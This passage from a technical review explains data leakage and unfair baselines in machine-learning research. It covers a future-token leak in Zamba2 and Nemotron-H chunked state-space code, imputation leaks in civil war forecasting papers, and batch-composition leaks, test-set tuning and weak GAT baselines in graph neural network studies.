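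State-space code usually splits a text into chunks so that it can process them in parallel. The chunk length is 256 tokens in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H. The code computes a summary of each chunk and then works out which summary of the earlier text each chunk should start from. Call the summaries of the first two chunks s₁ and s₂. A summary fades as it passes through later chunks. Let d₂ be the fraction that survives chunk 2 and d₃ the fraction that survives chunk 3. The model calculates each fraction from the tokens in that chunk. In a text of three chunks, the correct starting values are

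chunk 2: s₁

chunk 3: d₂ · s₁ + s₂

The code stores the fractions in a table with one row for each receiving chunk and one column for each sending chunk. It should add up the contributions along each row, over the sending chunks. The code for Zamba2 and Nemotron-H added them down each column instead, over the receiving chunks. Working through the lines that Kim and colleagues print gives these starting values:

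chunk 2: s₁ · (1 + d₂ + d₂ · d₃)

chunk 3: s₂ · (1 + d₃)

The starting value of chunk 2 now depends on d₃, and therefore on tokens in chunk 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s₁ = 10, s₂ = 4 and d₂ = 0.5, and that changing the last token of the text raises d₃ from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Starting value | Correct code, before and after the change | Faulty code, before | Faulty code, after |
|---|---|---|---|
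| Chunk 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chunk 2 | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| Chunk 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.4 |

The first chunk always starts from a zero state, so no information from later text leaks into it. This is why the leaks began at position 256 in Zamba2 and position 128 in Nemotron-H, counting from 0. The formulas also show that the code loses information from earlier text, because chunk 3 no longer receives anything from chunk 1.

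After finding the Zamba2 fault, Kim and colleagues read all six versions of this calculation in the library. Four matched the version for Mamba-2, the state-space design on which these models build. The Zamba2 and Nemotron-H versions did not, and Kim and colleagues predicted that Nemotron-H would leak too. They tested this prediction by changing the last token of texts of different lengths. The earlier values did not change with 64, 127 or 128 tokens, but changed by up to 0.74 with 192 tokens. In Zamba2, changing the token at position 400 altered outputs from position 256 onwards by up to 0.011.

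The leak in Zamba2 also appeared with random weights, so training did not cause it. Replacing the three faulty lines with the Mamba-2 version reduced the differences to exactly zero in both models, which is strong evidence that those lines were the only cause. The lines are identical in the two files, down to the spacing, so this is a single mistake that spread by copying. It does not show how common such faults are.

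Two other models, Jamba and Granite, showed differences of about 0.00001. To find out whether these were leaks, Kim and colleagues changed the numbers representing a later token by increasing amounts. In Zamba2, the effect on earlier positions grew with the size of the change, as it should if information is getting through. In Jamba and Granite, the effect stayed at the same tiny level, so Kim and colleagues attributed the differences to rounding.

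The faulty lines are in the library's plain PyTorch code (PyTorch is a common machine-learning framework). In version 5.7.0, which Kim and colleagues examined, this code runs on all ordinary processors, and on GPUs when two optional packages of faster GPU routines are missing. On GPUs with the packages installed, the library uses different code, which Kim and colleagues did not audit because they could not get the packages to work. Two research teams could therefore get different scores from the same checkpoint, depending on whether they had installed the packages.

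Kim and colleagues reported the Zamba2 fault to the library's maintainers and proposed a fix in pull request 47476. They first disclosed the Nemotron-H fault in the paper. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists two later changes that may have affected the faulty lines. Version 5.15.0, from August, reworked the library's models of this type, and version 5.18.0, from September, rewrote the Mamba-2 chunk calculation. Neither entry mentions the leak, so it is unclear whether these changes removed it. Version 5.15.0 also made the faster routines optional for such models, so more people will run the plain code unless they change a setting. Version 5.18.0 also fixed causality faults in two unrelated models, UMT5 and Doge.

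### When a clean result counts

Kim and colleagues nearly missed the defect because their first tests used only 48 tokens. All eight models passed, and Zamba2 would have too, because a text that fits into one chunk never runs the faulty part of the calculation. Even 257 tokens were too few for Zamba2, because the second chunk then contained only the token that the test had changed, leaving no earlier position in that chunk to compare. The test text must therefore extend well past the model's chunk length. It must also extend well past the window of any attention layer that covers only recent tokens, since a window longer than the text behaves like ordinary attention.

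Kim and colleagues have not applied this rule to Aether-7B-5Attn, a model from their own company, VIDRAFT. They tested it with 48 tokens, found no leak, and located all 16 faults they planted in it. Some of its layers use sliding windows, and the result covers those layers fully only if the windows are shorter than 48 tokens.

A clean result can also mean that the loaded model isn't working. Three models from another hybrid family, Falcon-H1, showed differences of exactly zero in every layer. But when Kim and colleagues planted 24 faults in each one, the test detected none of them. The loaded models were giving identical outputs for different inputs. They still produced plausible-looking numbers, so only the planted faults revealed the problem. Kim and colleagues suspected missing or incompatible software but did not find the cause, and they drew no conclusion about whether Falcon-H1 leaks.

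After this, they accepted a clean result only if the test also detected faults planted in the same loaded copy of the model. In the longer tests, their program for planting faults did not work with some model designs, so they call the clean results for those models provisional. One of these results is for a Falcon-H1 model that did respond to its input in the later test.

The test also misses faults that occur only with caching on, because it runs with caching off. SemanticDiff's *[Qwen3.5] Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward* shows one such fault in the transformers library. When a program submitted several new tokens together, the code ignored the stored summary of the earlier text and started again from zero. The prediction after the first new token therefore depended on whether other tokens were submitted with it. Finding this kind of fault requires comparing cached and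 uncached results, despite the false alarms.

### Effect on published scores

No published comparison is known to have changed because of the Zamba2 and Nemotron-H defect. Kim and colleagues measured how the defect changed the models' internal values and outputs, but not how it affected perplexity or benchmark scores, so there are no corrected scores to compare with the reported ones.

The defect could have made scores better or worse. Kim and colleagues warn that leaks lower the loss, which is likely when a model trains with the leak and learns to use it. But if Zyphra and Nvidia trained their models with correct code, the weights never adapted to the faulty values. Running those weights through the faulty code would then probably raise the loss, especially since the code also discards information from earlier chunks. This would make Zamba2 and Nemotron-H look weaker as baselines than they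 are. Scores on texts shorter than one chunk would be unaffected. Scoring the same long texts with the old and the corrected lines would show whether the defect raised or lowered the loss.

A leak in a different system shows that the effect on the loss can be very small. Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026), in *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future*, studied attention code from Nvidia that saves time by storing numbers in eight bits. Groups of 32 numbers share a scale, and in one step of the calculation each group spans 32 consecutive tokens. A large number at a later token makes the whole group's scale coarser, which can round small numbers at earlier tokens to zero. In one example, the only nonzero number before position 47 is about 0.000001, at position 32. Changing a number at position 55 from 0 to 1 rounds the number at position 32 to zero. This changes the output at position 47, even though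 the mask is correct throughout and gives position 55 a weight of zero.

Patel and colleagues measured this leak in two released Qwen3 models by comparing predictions from a full text with predictions from its prefix alone. The most likely next token differed in 0.39 to 0.50% of cases. With sixteen-bit arithmetic, where the leak does not occur, it still differed in 0.013 to 0.059% of cases because texts of different lengths lead to slightly different rounding.

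They also trained a model from scratch with each version of the code and measured the loss on held-back text.

| Attention code | Loss, texts of 4,096 tokens | Loss, texts of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen-bit, no leak | 3.0137 | 3.0756 |
| Eight-bit, with leak | 3.0150 | 3.0774 |
| Eight-bit, corrected by Patel and colleagues | 3.0129 | 3.0722 |

The leaky version had the highest loss in both columns, so there is no sign that the leak helped the model. The differences are also too small to show that it hurt. At 4,096 tokens, another corrected version, which uses sixteen-bit numbers for part of the calculation, had a loss of 3.0166, slightly higher than the leaky version's. A coarser scale shows only that some later number is large, which is much less useful for prediction than the next token itself.

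## Civil war prediction: missing values filled in with the test data

Political scientists try to predict whether a civil war will begin in a given country in a given year, from facts such as the country's income, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. Four papers reported that complex machine-learning models do this better than logistic regression, an older statistical method, and most claimed a large advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan found leaks in all four, and after they corrected them, the advantage shrank to almost nothing or reversed.

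New civil wars are rare. In a dataset by Hegre and Sambanis that three of the papers used, a war began in about 1.6% of the 7,140 country-years (one country in one year). A model that always predicts peace would be right about 98.4% of the time but miss every war. Instead of accuracy, researchers therefore often use AUC, which measures how well a model ranks the country-years in which a war began above the others (0.5 is guessing).

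Logistic regression gives each variable one weight, so raising a variable can only push the predicted risk in one direction. The decision trees in a random forest split the data using yes-or-no tests on the variables, so the forest can learn that the risk is low only when a variable lies within a certain range.

Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset Data*, reported that a random forest was significantly more accurate than logistic regression. The forest had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.77, 0.80 and 0.82 for three logistic regressions from earlier studies (summarised in Wang's 2018 comment on the paper). They also tested the models on later years, from 2001 to 2014, and reported that the forest predicted nine of twenty new wars and the logistic regressions predicted none.

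### How filling gaps can reveal the outcome

Datasets on countries have many gaps, and most models need a value in every cell. Researchers therefore impute the missing values, which means estimating them from the rest of the table. This leaks information about the test outcomes if they impute the training and test rows together and use the outcome as one of the predictors.

The next table shows this with invented values for farm exports as a percentage of a country's economy.

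| Country-year | Used for | Outcome | Recorded value | Filled in using the outcome | Filled in without the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training | Peace | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | Training | Peace | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C | Training | War | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| D | Training | War | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| E | Test | Peace | Missing | 11 | 16.5 |
| F | Test | War | Missing | 22 | 16.5 |

Filling each gap with the average of the rows with the same outcome gives E a value of 11 and F a value of 22. A model that has learned from A to D that high values go with war will then get both test rows right, although nobody recorded exports for either. If each gap is filled with the average of all training rows instead, E and F are identical and the model cannot tell them apart. This second result reflects how the model would perform in real use, because nobody knows next year's outcome when filling in the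 table.

Muchlinski and colleagues used a more elaborate method, a function called `rfImpute`, but it had the same fault. Kapoor and Narayanan found that over 95% of the values in the test data for later years were missing. For 70 of the 90 variables, the test data had no values at all. Most of the test values given to the models were therefore estimates made using the outcomes the models were meant to predict.

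Agricultural exports, the real counterpart of the invented variable, were important to the forest's predictions. Their recorded values for war and peace overlapped considerably, but the values that `rfImpute` filled in for the two outcomes did not overlap at all. In the test data, the values for peaceful rows were clustered in a narrow range, close to the values filled in for peaceful rows in the training data. A decision tree can isolate such a range with two splits, while logistic regression cannot, so the leak helped the forest more.

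Kapoor and Narayanan also simulated the leak. They generated 2,000 cases, half of them wars, with a single variable, which was a random number with a standard deviation of 1, plus 1 if the case was a war. They deleted a share of the values, filled the gaps using `rfImpute` on all rows, and tested a random forest on half of the cases. The measured accuracy rose as they deleted more data. With no values missing, the best possible rule is right only about 69% of the time. With 95% missing, accuracy without the leak could be at most about 51%, because a model can only guess at the cases with gaps.

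### Leaks in four of twelve papers

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 124 papers by searching for work on predicting civil war published between January 2016 and May 2021 and adding papers cited in a recent review. Fifteen of the 124 focused on predicting civil war and used separate training and test data, and 12 of those shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan read the code of all 12 and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

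They re-analysed the test on later years from the paper by Muchlinski and colleagues. The logistic regressions are named after the researchers who designed them.

| Model | Reported AUC | Reproduced AUC | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
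| Logistic regression, Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The leak had raised the scores of all four models. Without it, the forest's score fell by 0.31, while the logistic regressions' scores fell by between 0.14 and 0.26. The forest dropped from first place to second.

Some of the drop in the corrected scores may come from a change of program rather than from removing the leak. `rfImpute` cannot fill a variable that has no recorded values, so Kapoor and Narayanan switched to `mice`, which learned from the training rows only. They also warn that data with 95% of its values missing is a poor test even without a leak. The corrected scores refute the forest's reported advantage, but they are weak evidence of how the models would do with real measurements.

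Two other papers provide better evidence because their data had fewer gaps. In *Do the robot*, Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) proposed ways to improve forecasts and used them to build their own random forest. Wang tested two kinds of boosted trees, which are built in sequence so that each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Both papers reused a version of the Hegre and Sambanis data that Muchlinski and colleagues had released with the gaps already filled. In the original data, 17.4% of the values were missing, including about half of those for agricultural exports.

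Colaresi and Mahmood inherited this error. They trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, but the leak remained because the missing values had been filled in before the split, using outcomes from both parts. The released file also listed 777 country-years as peaceful that had no outcome in the original data. Kapoor and Narayanan could not determine how this happened.

They went back to the original data and filled the gaps in the training and test rows separately. The reproduced scores for both papers matched the reported ones.

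| Model | Colaresi and Mahmood, reported | Colaresi and Mahmood, corrected | Wang, reported | Wang, corrected | Wang, corrected and tested on later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Fearon and Laitin | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression, Collier and Hoeffler | – | – | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression, Hegre and Sambanis | – | – | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
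| Random forest, Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Random forest, Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| AdaBoost (boosted trees) | – | – | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | – | – | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The correction lowered the complex models' scores by 0.12 to 0.16 and left those of most logistic regressions almost unchanged. In Wang's comparison, the best complex model's lead over the best logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01. In Colaresi and Mahmood's, the best complex model went from leading by 0.14 to trailing by 0.04. Their random forest still beat the one by Muchlinski and colleagues by 0.02, the same margin as before.

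The last column shows the results with another leak removed. Wang used cross-validation, which divides the data into several parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. The parts mixed data from all years, which caused temporal leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on the years before 1988 and tested them on later ones, two of the three logistic regressions beat every complex model and the third tied with the best.

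Some leakage may remain in the corrected scores. For these two papers, Kapoor and Narayanan still used `rfImpute`, which requires the outcome of every row it fills. The test outcomes could therefore have influenced the test inputs, even though the training rows were separate. Kapoor and Narayanan describe these scores as a possible upper bound, because a forecaster in practice may not have a whole batch of test rows to use when filling gaps. Any remaining leakage would probably raise the forests' scores most, so removing it is unlikely to restore their lead.

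The fourth paper, by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, had a different leak. It predicted whether a civil war was under way, rather than whether one would begin, and reported accuracies of 99.0% for AdaBoost and 98.7% for logistic regression. But the inputs included variables that revealed the outcome, such as the number of civil wars in progress according to other datasets. Kapoor and Narayanan removed these variables and used the previous year's values for four others that a war can change, including population and income per head.

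| Method | Reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Logistic regression | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Always predict peace | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Predict the same as last year | Not tested | 97.5% |

This paper's baseline, which always predicted peace, was also too weak. Wars usually last more than a year, so predicting the previous year's outcome does as well as the 97% that looked impressive against that baseline. With the leak removed, none of the models beat this stronger baseline, which needs no training.

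### Replies from the criticised researchers

The paper by Muchlinski and colleagues drew criticism before anyone noticed the imputation leak. Gill, who edited *Political Analysis*, recounts in *Adventures in Replication* (2019) that the journal had checked the paper's code in-house without finding the errors. In 2017 the journal received two independent critiques, one from Wang and one from Neunhoeffer and Sternberg. It published both with a reply by Muchlinski and colleagues, *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018).

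Wang pointed out that the random forest's AUC was 0.91 in the text but 0.97 in a figure, because the figure showed a model scored on its own training data. Muchlinski and colleagues accepted this and corrected the figure, but kept the 0.91 because Wang had reproduced it with cross-validation.

Wang also objected that the forest predicted far too many wars. Its average predicted risk was 33.6%, about twenty times the actual rate. Muchlinski and colleagues called this objection misleading, since logistic regression avoids false alarms only by never predicting a war, and AUC accounts for both false alarms and missed wars. They are right that a method that never predicts a war is useless, but AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it cannot show whether an average predicted risk of 33.6% is realistic.

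The most serious criticism concerned the test on later years. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg reported in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it* (2018) that the published code drew 737 predictions at random from those for the old data and compared them with the outcomes in the later years, for which it had made no predictions. Muchlinski and colleagues replied that they had run a genuine test, but that a team member had posted the wrong files and later lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the data and code and got similar results. Fleisig, Klein and Sun ran the rebuilt files for *Replication and extension of Muchlinski et al. (2016)* (2020) and found that the forest predicted ten of the twenty wars, one more than in the original paper.

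The reply therefore settled whether the result could be reproduced, but not whether it was valid. Kapoor and Narayanan later found the imputation leak in the rebuilt files.

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg had also trained the forest on data up to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000. They scored it with the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that penalises false alarms heavily when events are rare. The forest scored 0.43 on its training data but only 0.07 on the later years, where guessing would score about 0.015. Muchlinski and colleagues answered that 1989 was a bad year for the split because the end of the Cold War had changed the pattern of civil wars. They added that Colaresi and Mahmood had got results similar to theirs even with the same split.

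Muchlinski and colleagues cited Colaresi and Mahmood's paper and Wang's as support for their conclusion, but both papers had used Muchlinski and colleagues' filled-in data, so this support was weaker than it looked. Jessica Hullman (2021) warns in *What is a claim in ML-oriented research, and when is it not reproducible?* that papers that reuse faulty data can seem to confirm a claim independently.

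None of these exchanges includes a published reply to the leakage finding. Kapoor and Narayanan thank Muchlinski, Wang and Kaufman for their responses to drafts but do not describe the responses. On the project's website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, they write that such a failure does not prove a claim wrong or a researcher careless, and that Narayanan has had several in his own work.

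### Few wars and wide uncertainty

The corrected scores do not support a large advantage for complex models, but the tests contain too few wars to establish that the two kinds of model are equally good. AUC is the share of peaceful cases that the model ranked below a war, averaged over all the wars in the test. The later-years test of Muchlinski and colleagues had 19 wars, so moving a single war from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the AUC by 1/19, or about 0.05, which is more than the 0.04 by which the forest trailed after correction. In Colaresi and Mahmood's test, which had 29 wars, the same move changes the AUC by about 0.03.

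Nine of the 12 papers reported neither uncertainty nor significance tests when comparing models. Kapoor and Narayanan examined one of them, by Blair and Sambanis, whose test data had only 11 wars. The paper's model, based on theories of how conflicts escalate, had an AUC of 0.85 and appeared to beat four alternatives. The 95% confidence interval for that AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and none of the four differences was statistically significant.

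Blair and Sambanis had also calculated AUC from a smoothed curve. Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) criticised this choice in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that using the unsmoothed curve completely changes the results. Blair and Sambanis discussed the point in a rebuttal. They had tested many versions of their models, but Kapoor and Narayanan note that it is unclear whether this helps with the uncertainty that comes from having so few wars.

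Fleisig and colleagues used the same variables to predict annual deaths per head from conflicts within states from 1992 to 2000, rather than whether a war would begin. The random forest had an average error of 0.000087, worse than linear regression's 0.000074, but a boosted-tree model did slightly better than both, at 0.000072. The ranking of simple and complex models thus depended on the outcome and on which complex model they chose.

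More detailed data may help with some forecasts and not others. Blattman and colleagues used two decades of local records from Colombia and Indonesia, with hundreds of risk factors. Their machine-learning models reliably identified places where violence persisted but were poor at predicting new outbreaks, the task closer to the one in most of the civil war papers. *Beyond Closed Doors* (2025), a thesis on forecasting armed conflict, tested newer models on data from 1989 to 2024. Its open-source models matched or slightly beat existing closed-source systems, but that comparison does not show whether complex models outperform logistic regression.

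## Graph neural networks: test batches that gave away the answer

A graph consists of items, called nodes, and the links between them. Many graphs contain several types of nodes and links. A graph of data from the music website Last.fm, for example, has nodes for users, artists and tags such as "rock", and it links users to the artists they play and artists to their tags. Researchers use such graphs for two main tasks. In node classification, a model predicts a node's category, such as a scientist's research area. In link prediction, it predicts whether two nodes are linked, for example whether a user plays a certain artist.

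A graph neural network represents each node as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates the list using the node's neighbours. Two simple, common baselines are the graph convolutional network (GCN), which takes a fixed average over the neighbours, and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each one. Neither distinguishes between types of node or link. Around 2019 and 2020, researchers proposed many specialised networks that do, and reported that these beat GCN and GAT.

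Lv, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Are we really making much progress?*, audited 12 specialised networks using the official code, data and settings where they could. The developers of one network, HetSANN, had not released their data and did not reply to questions, and another, HGT, came with graphs of more than 10 million nodes, too large for most of the other networks. For five of the 12, Lv and colleagues compared reported and reproduced scores in node classification. They found a leak in one network, MAGNN, test-set tuning in another, RSHN, and several papers that had given GAT only part of the graph.

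### The MAGNN leak

*MAGNN* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented a network based on metapaths, which are fixed sequences of node types. For example, the metapath author–paper–author connects people who wrote a paper together. An earlier network, HAN, used only the two ends of each path, but MAGNN also uses the nodes in between.

Fu and colleagues tested link prediction on Last.fm data with 1,892 users and 17,632 artists. The test data contained 18,567 true user–artist pairs and the same number of false pairs, drawn at random from the pairs with no link. MAGNN had an AUC of 98.91%, compared with 93.40% for HAN and 92.36% for GAT.

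Programs usually process data in small groups called batches. Lv and colleagues found that MAGNN's code loaded the true pairs and the false pairs one after the other, in both training and testing, so every batch contained only one kind. This would be harmless if the network scored each pair independently. But according to Lv and colleagues, MAGNN used batch normalisation, which adjusts each value by the mean and standard deviation of its batch:

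normalised value = (value − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

The layer then applies the same learned scale and shift to every pair. A pair's score therefore depends partly on the other pairs in its batch, and here those all had the same answer.

To see how this can reveal the answer, suppose the network has a single clue about each user-artist pair, which is 1 if the artist shares a tag with artists the user already plays and 0 if not. The clue is 1 for three of four true pairs and one of four false pairs.

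| Batch | Clues | Mean | Standard deviation | A clue of 0 becomes | A clue of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four true pairs | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| Four false pairs | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| Mixed: two true, two false | 1, 1 and 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed: the other two of each | 1, 0 and 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The clue alone gives an AUC of 75%. In the separate batches, −1.73 and 0.58 occur only for true pairs, and −0.58 and 1.73 only for false ones, so later layers can learn this pattern and reach an AUC of 100%. In the mixed batches, a clue of 1 becomes 1.00 whether the pair is true or false, so the AUC falls back to 75%. Real batches are less regular, but a real network has many values per pair that could contain such a pattern.

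When Lv and colleagues shuffled the test set so that each batch contained both kinds of pair, MAGNN's AUC fell from 98.91% to 71.49%. Shuffling changes only which pairs the program processes together, so it would not have affected a network that scored each pair independently. The drop is strong evidence that the makeup of the batches revealed the answers.

It is less certain which calculation leaked the answer. The formulas that define MAGNN in the paper do not include batch normalisation. Batch normalisation also usually uses averages stored during training when a network is tested, so the order of the test pairs would not matter. The formulas do, however, average values over all nodes of one type to decide how much weight each metapath gets. If the code averages over only the nodes in the current batch, it could leak the answer in a similar way. Lv and colleagues did not test the two explanations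 separately.

The shuffled score of 71.49% probably underestimates MAGNN's ability. Lv and colleagues describe shuffling only the test set, so the network still trained on separated batches and may have learned to rely on them, as DisDis relied on leaked positions. With this score, MAGNN would fall from first to ninth of the ten methods in its own paper. But that ranking would compare one shuffled score with nine unshuffled ones, and some of the other networks may have had the same leak.

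Lv and colleagues' benchmark gives a better comparison, because it tests all networks on the same data with the same procedure. On its version of Last.fm, MAGNN had an AUC of 56.81%, slightly below GAT (58.56%) and GCN (59.17%). These scores are low because the two nodes in each false pair are only two links apart, which makes false pairs harder to tell from true ones. Lv and colleagues had first tried random false pairs, as in the MAGNN paper, but most models then made nearly perfect predictions. Those predictions are another sign that a MAGNN trained on mixed batches would have scored above 71.49% on the original test.

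Other researchers could easily repeat the error. In the instructions for the official code, Fu and colleagues tell users to run the Last.fm script and do not mention the leak. The popular library PyTorch Geometric also distributes the dataset, and its Last.fm loader reads the true and false pairs from two separate files. Storing them separately is fine as long as the program mixes them before forming batches.

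Mixing true and false pairs in a fixed proportion can cause a different problem. Maguire and Dasmahapatra (2026), in *Mini-Batch Class Composition Bias in Link Prediction*, studied six networks trained on batches that were about half true links and half false ones. Because the proportion hardly varied, a network with batch normalisation could learn to split every batch in half. When they gave the trained networks a batch of only true links, most of the networks rejected about half of the links.

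They then retrained the networks with a random proportion of true links in each batch and measured hits@100, the share of true links that score higher than the 100th-highest-scoring false link. On a graph of research collaborations, GCN fell from 42.0% to 16.4%. Two specialised link predictors fell much less, ELPH from 66.6% to 63.4% and BUDDY from 65.9% to 64.4%, but this moved BUDDY ahead of ELPH.

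Maguire and Dasmahapatra conclude that the usual training inflates scores, but on one dataset all six networks did better with random proportions. Very lopsided batches may also make training harder, so GCN's drop may not come entirely from removing a false gain. There is clearer evidence that random proportions affected what the networks learned, because their internal values then separated the node categories better. This improvement disappeared in two networks when Maguire and Dasmahapatra removed batch normalisation. A half-and-half batch does not reveal whether any particular link is true, unlike the batches in MAGNN.

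### Test-set tuning in RSHN

RSHN's official code had no validation data. Its developers chose the settings on the test data and then reported the accuracy from the training round that scored best on it. This is test-set tuning, the fault that Zhang and Zhao found in Orcetra. In *Impacts of Data Splitting Strategies on Parameterized Link Prediction Algorithms*, Bi and Zhou (2025) say it was once common in link prediction too.

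Lv and colleagues ran GAT under the same faulty procedure, on the three small datasets from the RSHN paper.

| Dataset | RSHN, reported and reproduced | GAT, reported | GAT, rerun by Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFB | 97.22% | 91.67% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 82.35% | 72.06% | 80.88% |
| BGS | 93.10% | 66.32% | 100% |

RSHN's lead over GAT disappeared on two datasets and shrank from 10.3 points to 1.5 on the third. The rerun kept the fault to give both networks the same advantage, so none of these scores is corrected, and the 100% scores do not mean that GAT has solved the task. The differences may also amount to very few answers. On AIFB, 97.22% is 35 correct out of 36, so GAT's lead could be a single answer.

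### GAT with only part of the graph

The most widespread fault made the baselines too weak. HAN combines several metapath graphs, each of which connects nodes of one type by one metapath. The HAN paper gave GCN and GAT only one such graph. It reported their best result among the available metapaths, but a single graph still leaves out a lot of information. A graph of co-authors, for example, does not show which authors publish at the same conferences. Later papers, including the MAGNN paper, copied this setup, and the HetGNN paper gave GAT a sample of the graph instead of the whole graph.

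This made the comparison unfair, though it is not a leak, because GAT could have used the rest of the graph too. Lv and colleagues gave GAT the complete graph without the type labels, and kept the input features only for the nodes it had to classify. The next table shows some of the results in macro-F1. This score balances missed cases against false alarms in each category, then averages over the categories, and 100 is perfect. ACM and DBLP are graphs of scientific publications, and IMDB is a graph of films.

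| Specialised network and dataset | Network, reported | Network, reproduced | GAT, reported | GAT, whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, ACM | 91.89 | 90.94 | 90.55 | 92.08 |
| GTN, DBLP | 94.18 | 92.95 | 93.71 | 94.18 |
| GTN, IMDB | 60.92 | 57.53 | 58.14 | 58.86 |
| HetGNN, academic graph (10% for training) | 97.8 | 97.06 | 96.2 | 98.25 |
| MAGNN, DBLP | 93.13 | 92.81 | 91.05 | 94.40 |

GAT had trailed in every row, but it led in every row against the reproduced scores. It was ahead in 13 of the 14 pairs of scores in the whole comparison, which includes three pairs for RSHN. Some of the leads are small, and Lv and colleagues found no significant difference between GAT and GTN. But training GTN on DBLP took 12 hours and 120 GB of memory, while GAT needed 10 seconds and 1 GB.

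The result does not hold for all simple networks. GCN also received the whole graph and beat HAN, but on DBLP it scored 88.31, below MAGNN's 92.81. Tuning may also explain some of GAT's success. Lv and colleagues describe their GAT as well tuned, while the specialised networks ran with their published settings.

Lv and colleagues' benchmark is fairer on this point because they tuned every network on validation data. GAT had a higher macro-F1 than all eight specialised networks on DBLP and ACM. It scored lower than HGT on IMDB (58.94 against 63.00) and lower than RGCN on Freebase, a graph of general knowledge (40.74 against 46.78). GAT was therefore a much stronger baseline than the earlier papers had suggested, but not always the best choice. Their own network, Simple-HGN, which adds link types and two other known techniques to GAT, had the highest score on all four datasets.

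### A simple network, retuned

Yang, Zhao and Shen repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Are Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks Truly Effective for Node Classification?* (first posted October 2025, since revised), with 20 specialised networks and 21 datasets. Their simple baseline was RGCN, which works like GCN but has separate weights for each type of link. After extensive tuning, RGCN beat most of the others.

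Yang and colleagues' most striking example is MUTAG, where they give RGCN's accuracy as 72.06% before tuning and 84.58% after. The first number is doubtful because Lv and colleagues list it as GAT's score in the RSHN paper. They also list 91.67% as GAT's score on AIFB, which Yang and colleagues give as RGCN's earlier score. One of the two teams has apparently mislabelled the baseline, so the 12.5-point difference may not measure the effect of tuning RGCN. The tuned score is still higher than RSHN's 82.35%.

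Tuning only the baseline would unfairly disadvantage the other networks, so Yang and colleagues retuned those too and included a table of the results in the revised version. These are some of the results, given as accuracy for MUTAG and macro-F1 for the other datasets. RGCN's scores on DBLP differ between rows because the original papers used different versions of the data.

| Network and dataset | Published settings | Retuned | RGCN, retuned |
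|---|---|---|---|
| RSHN, MUTAG | 82.35 | 82.40 | 84.58 |
| HAN, ACM | 90.63 | 92.10 | 92.45 |
| MAGNN, DBLP | 92.81 | 92.85 | 93.06 |
| HGT, DBLP | 86.40 | 89.97 | 93.06 |
| PHGT, ACM | 84.78 | 85.79 | 94.11 |
| HGSL, ACM | 92.95 | 92.95 | 92.63 |
| SlotGAT, DBLP | 94.86 | 94.99 | 94.65 |
| SeHGNN, DBLP | 94.90 | 95.11 | 94.65 |
| MECCH, DBLP | 93.99 | 94.45 | 93.87 |

RGCN still beats most of the networks, but HGSL, SlotGAT, SeHGNN and MECCH beat it on some datasets, by at most 0.6 points. RGCN's largest leads also need caution. PHGT's developers had reported 93.79 on ACM, but Yang and colleagues could reproduce only 84.78. RGCN's 8-point lead over PHGT after retuning may therefore come from a problem in the rerun, since its lead over PHGT's reported score is only 0.3 points.

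Yang and colleagues' description does not quite support their claim that they tuned all networks to exactly the same extent. They searched the same ranges for eight common settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, wherever a network had them. But they left settings that only one network has at their official values, so a complex network's most distinctive parts went untuned.

The number of attempts may also have differed between networks. The full search covers about 4.7 million combinations of eight settings, and a network that lacks some of those settings has far fewer combinations to try. The comparison is much fairer than one that uses published settings, but it probably still favours RGCN.

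The experiments support the claim that more complicated designs have brought little or no reliable improvement over a well-tuned RGCN. Yang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a network's design has no causal effect on its performance, since retuned networks still differ by several points on the same data.

They also found that type information is useful. When they retrained RGCN on the graph without types, its macro-F1 on one version of ACM fell from 93.21 to 82.30. This seems to conflict with the success of GAT, which ignores types, and with Lv and colleagues' finding that adding link types to their own network helped only slightly. Lv and colleagues suspect that the input features already reveal a node's type. GAT can also learn to give some neighbours more weight than others, which RGCN without types cannot do.

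### Duplicate articles in squirrel and chameleon

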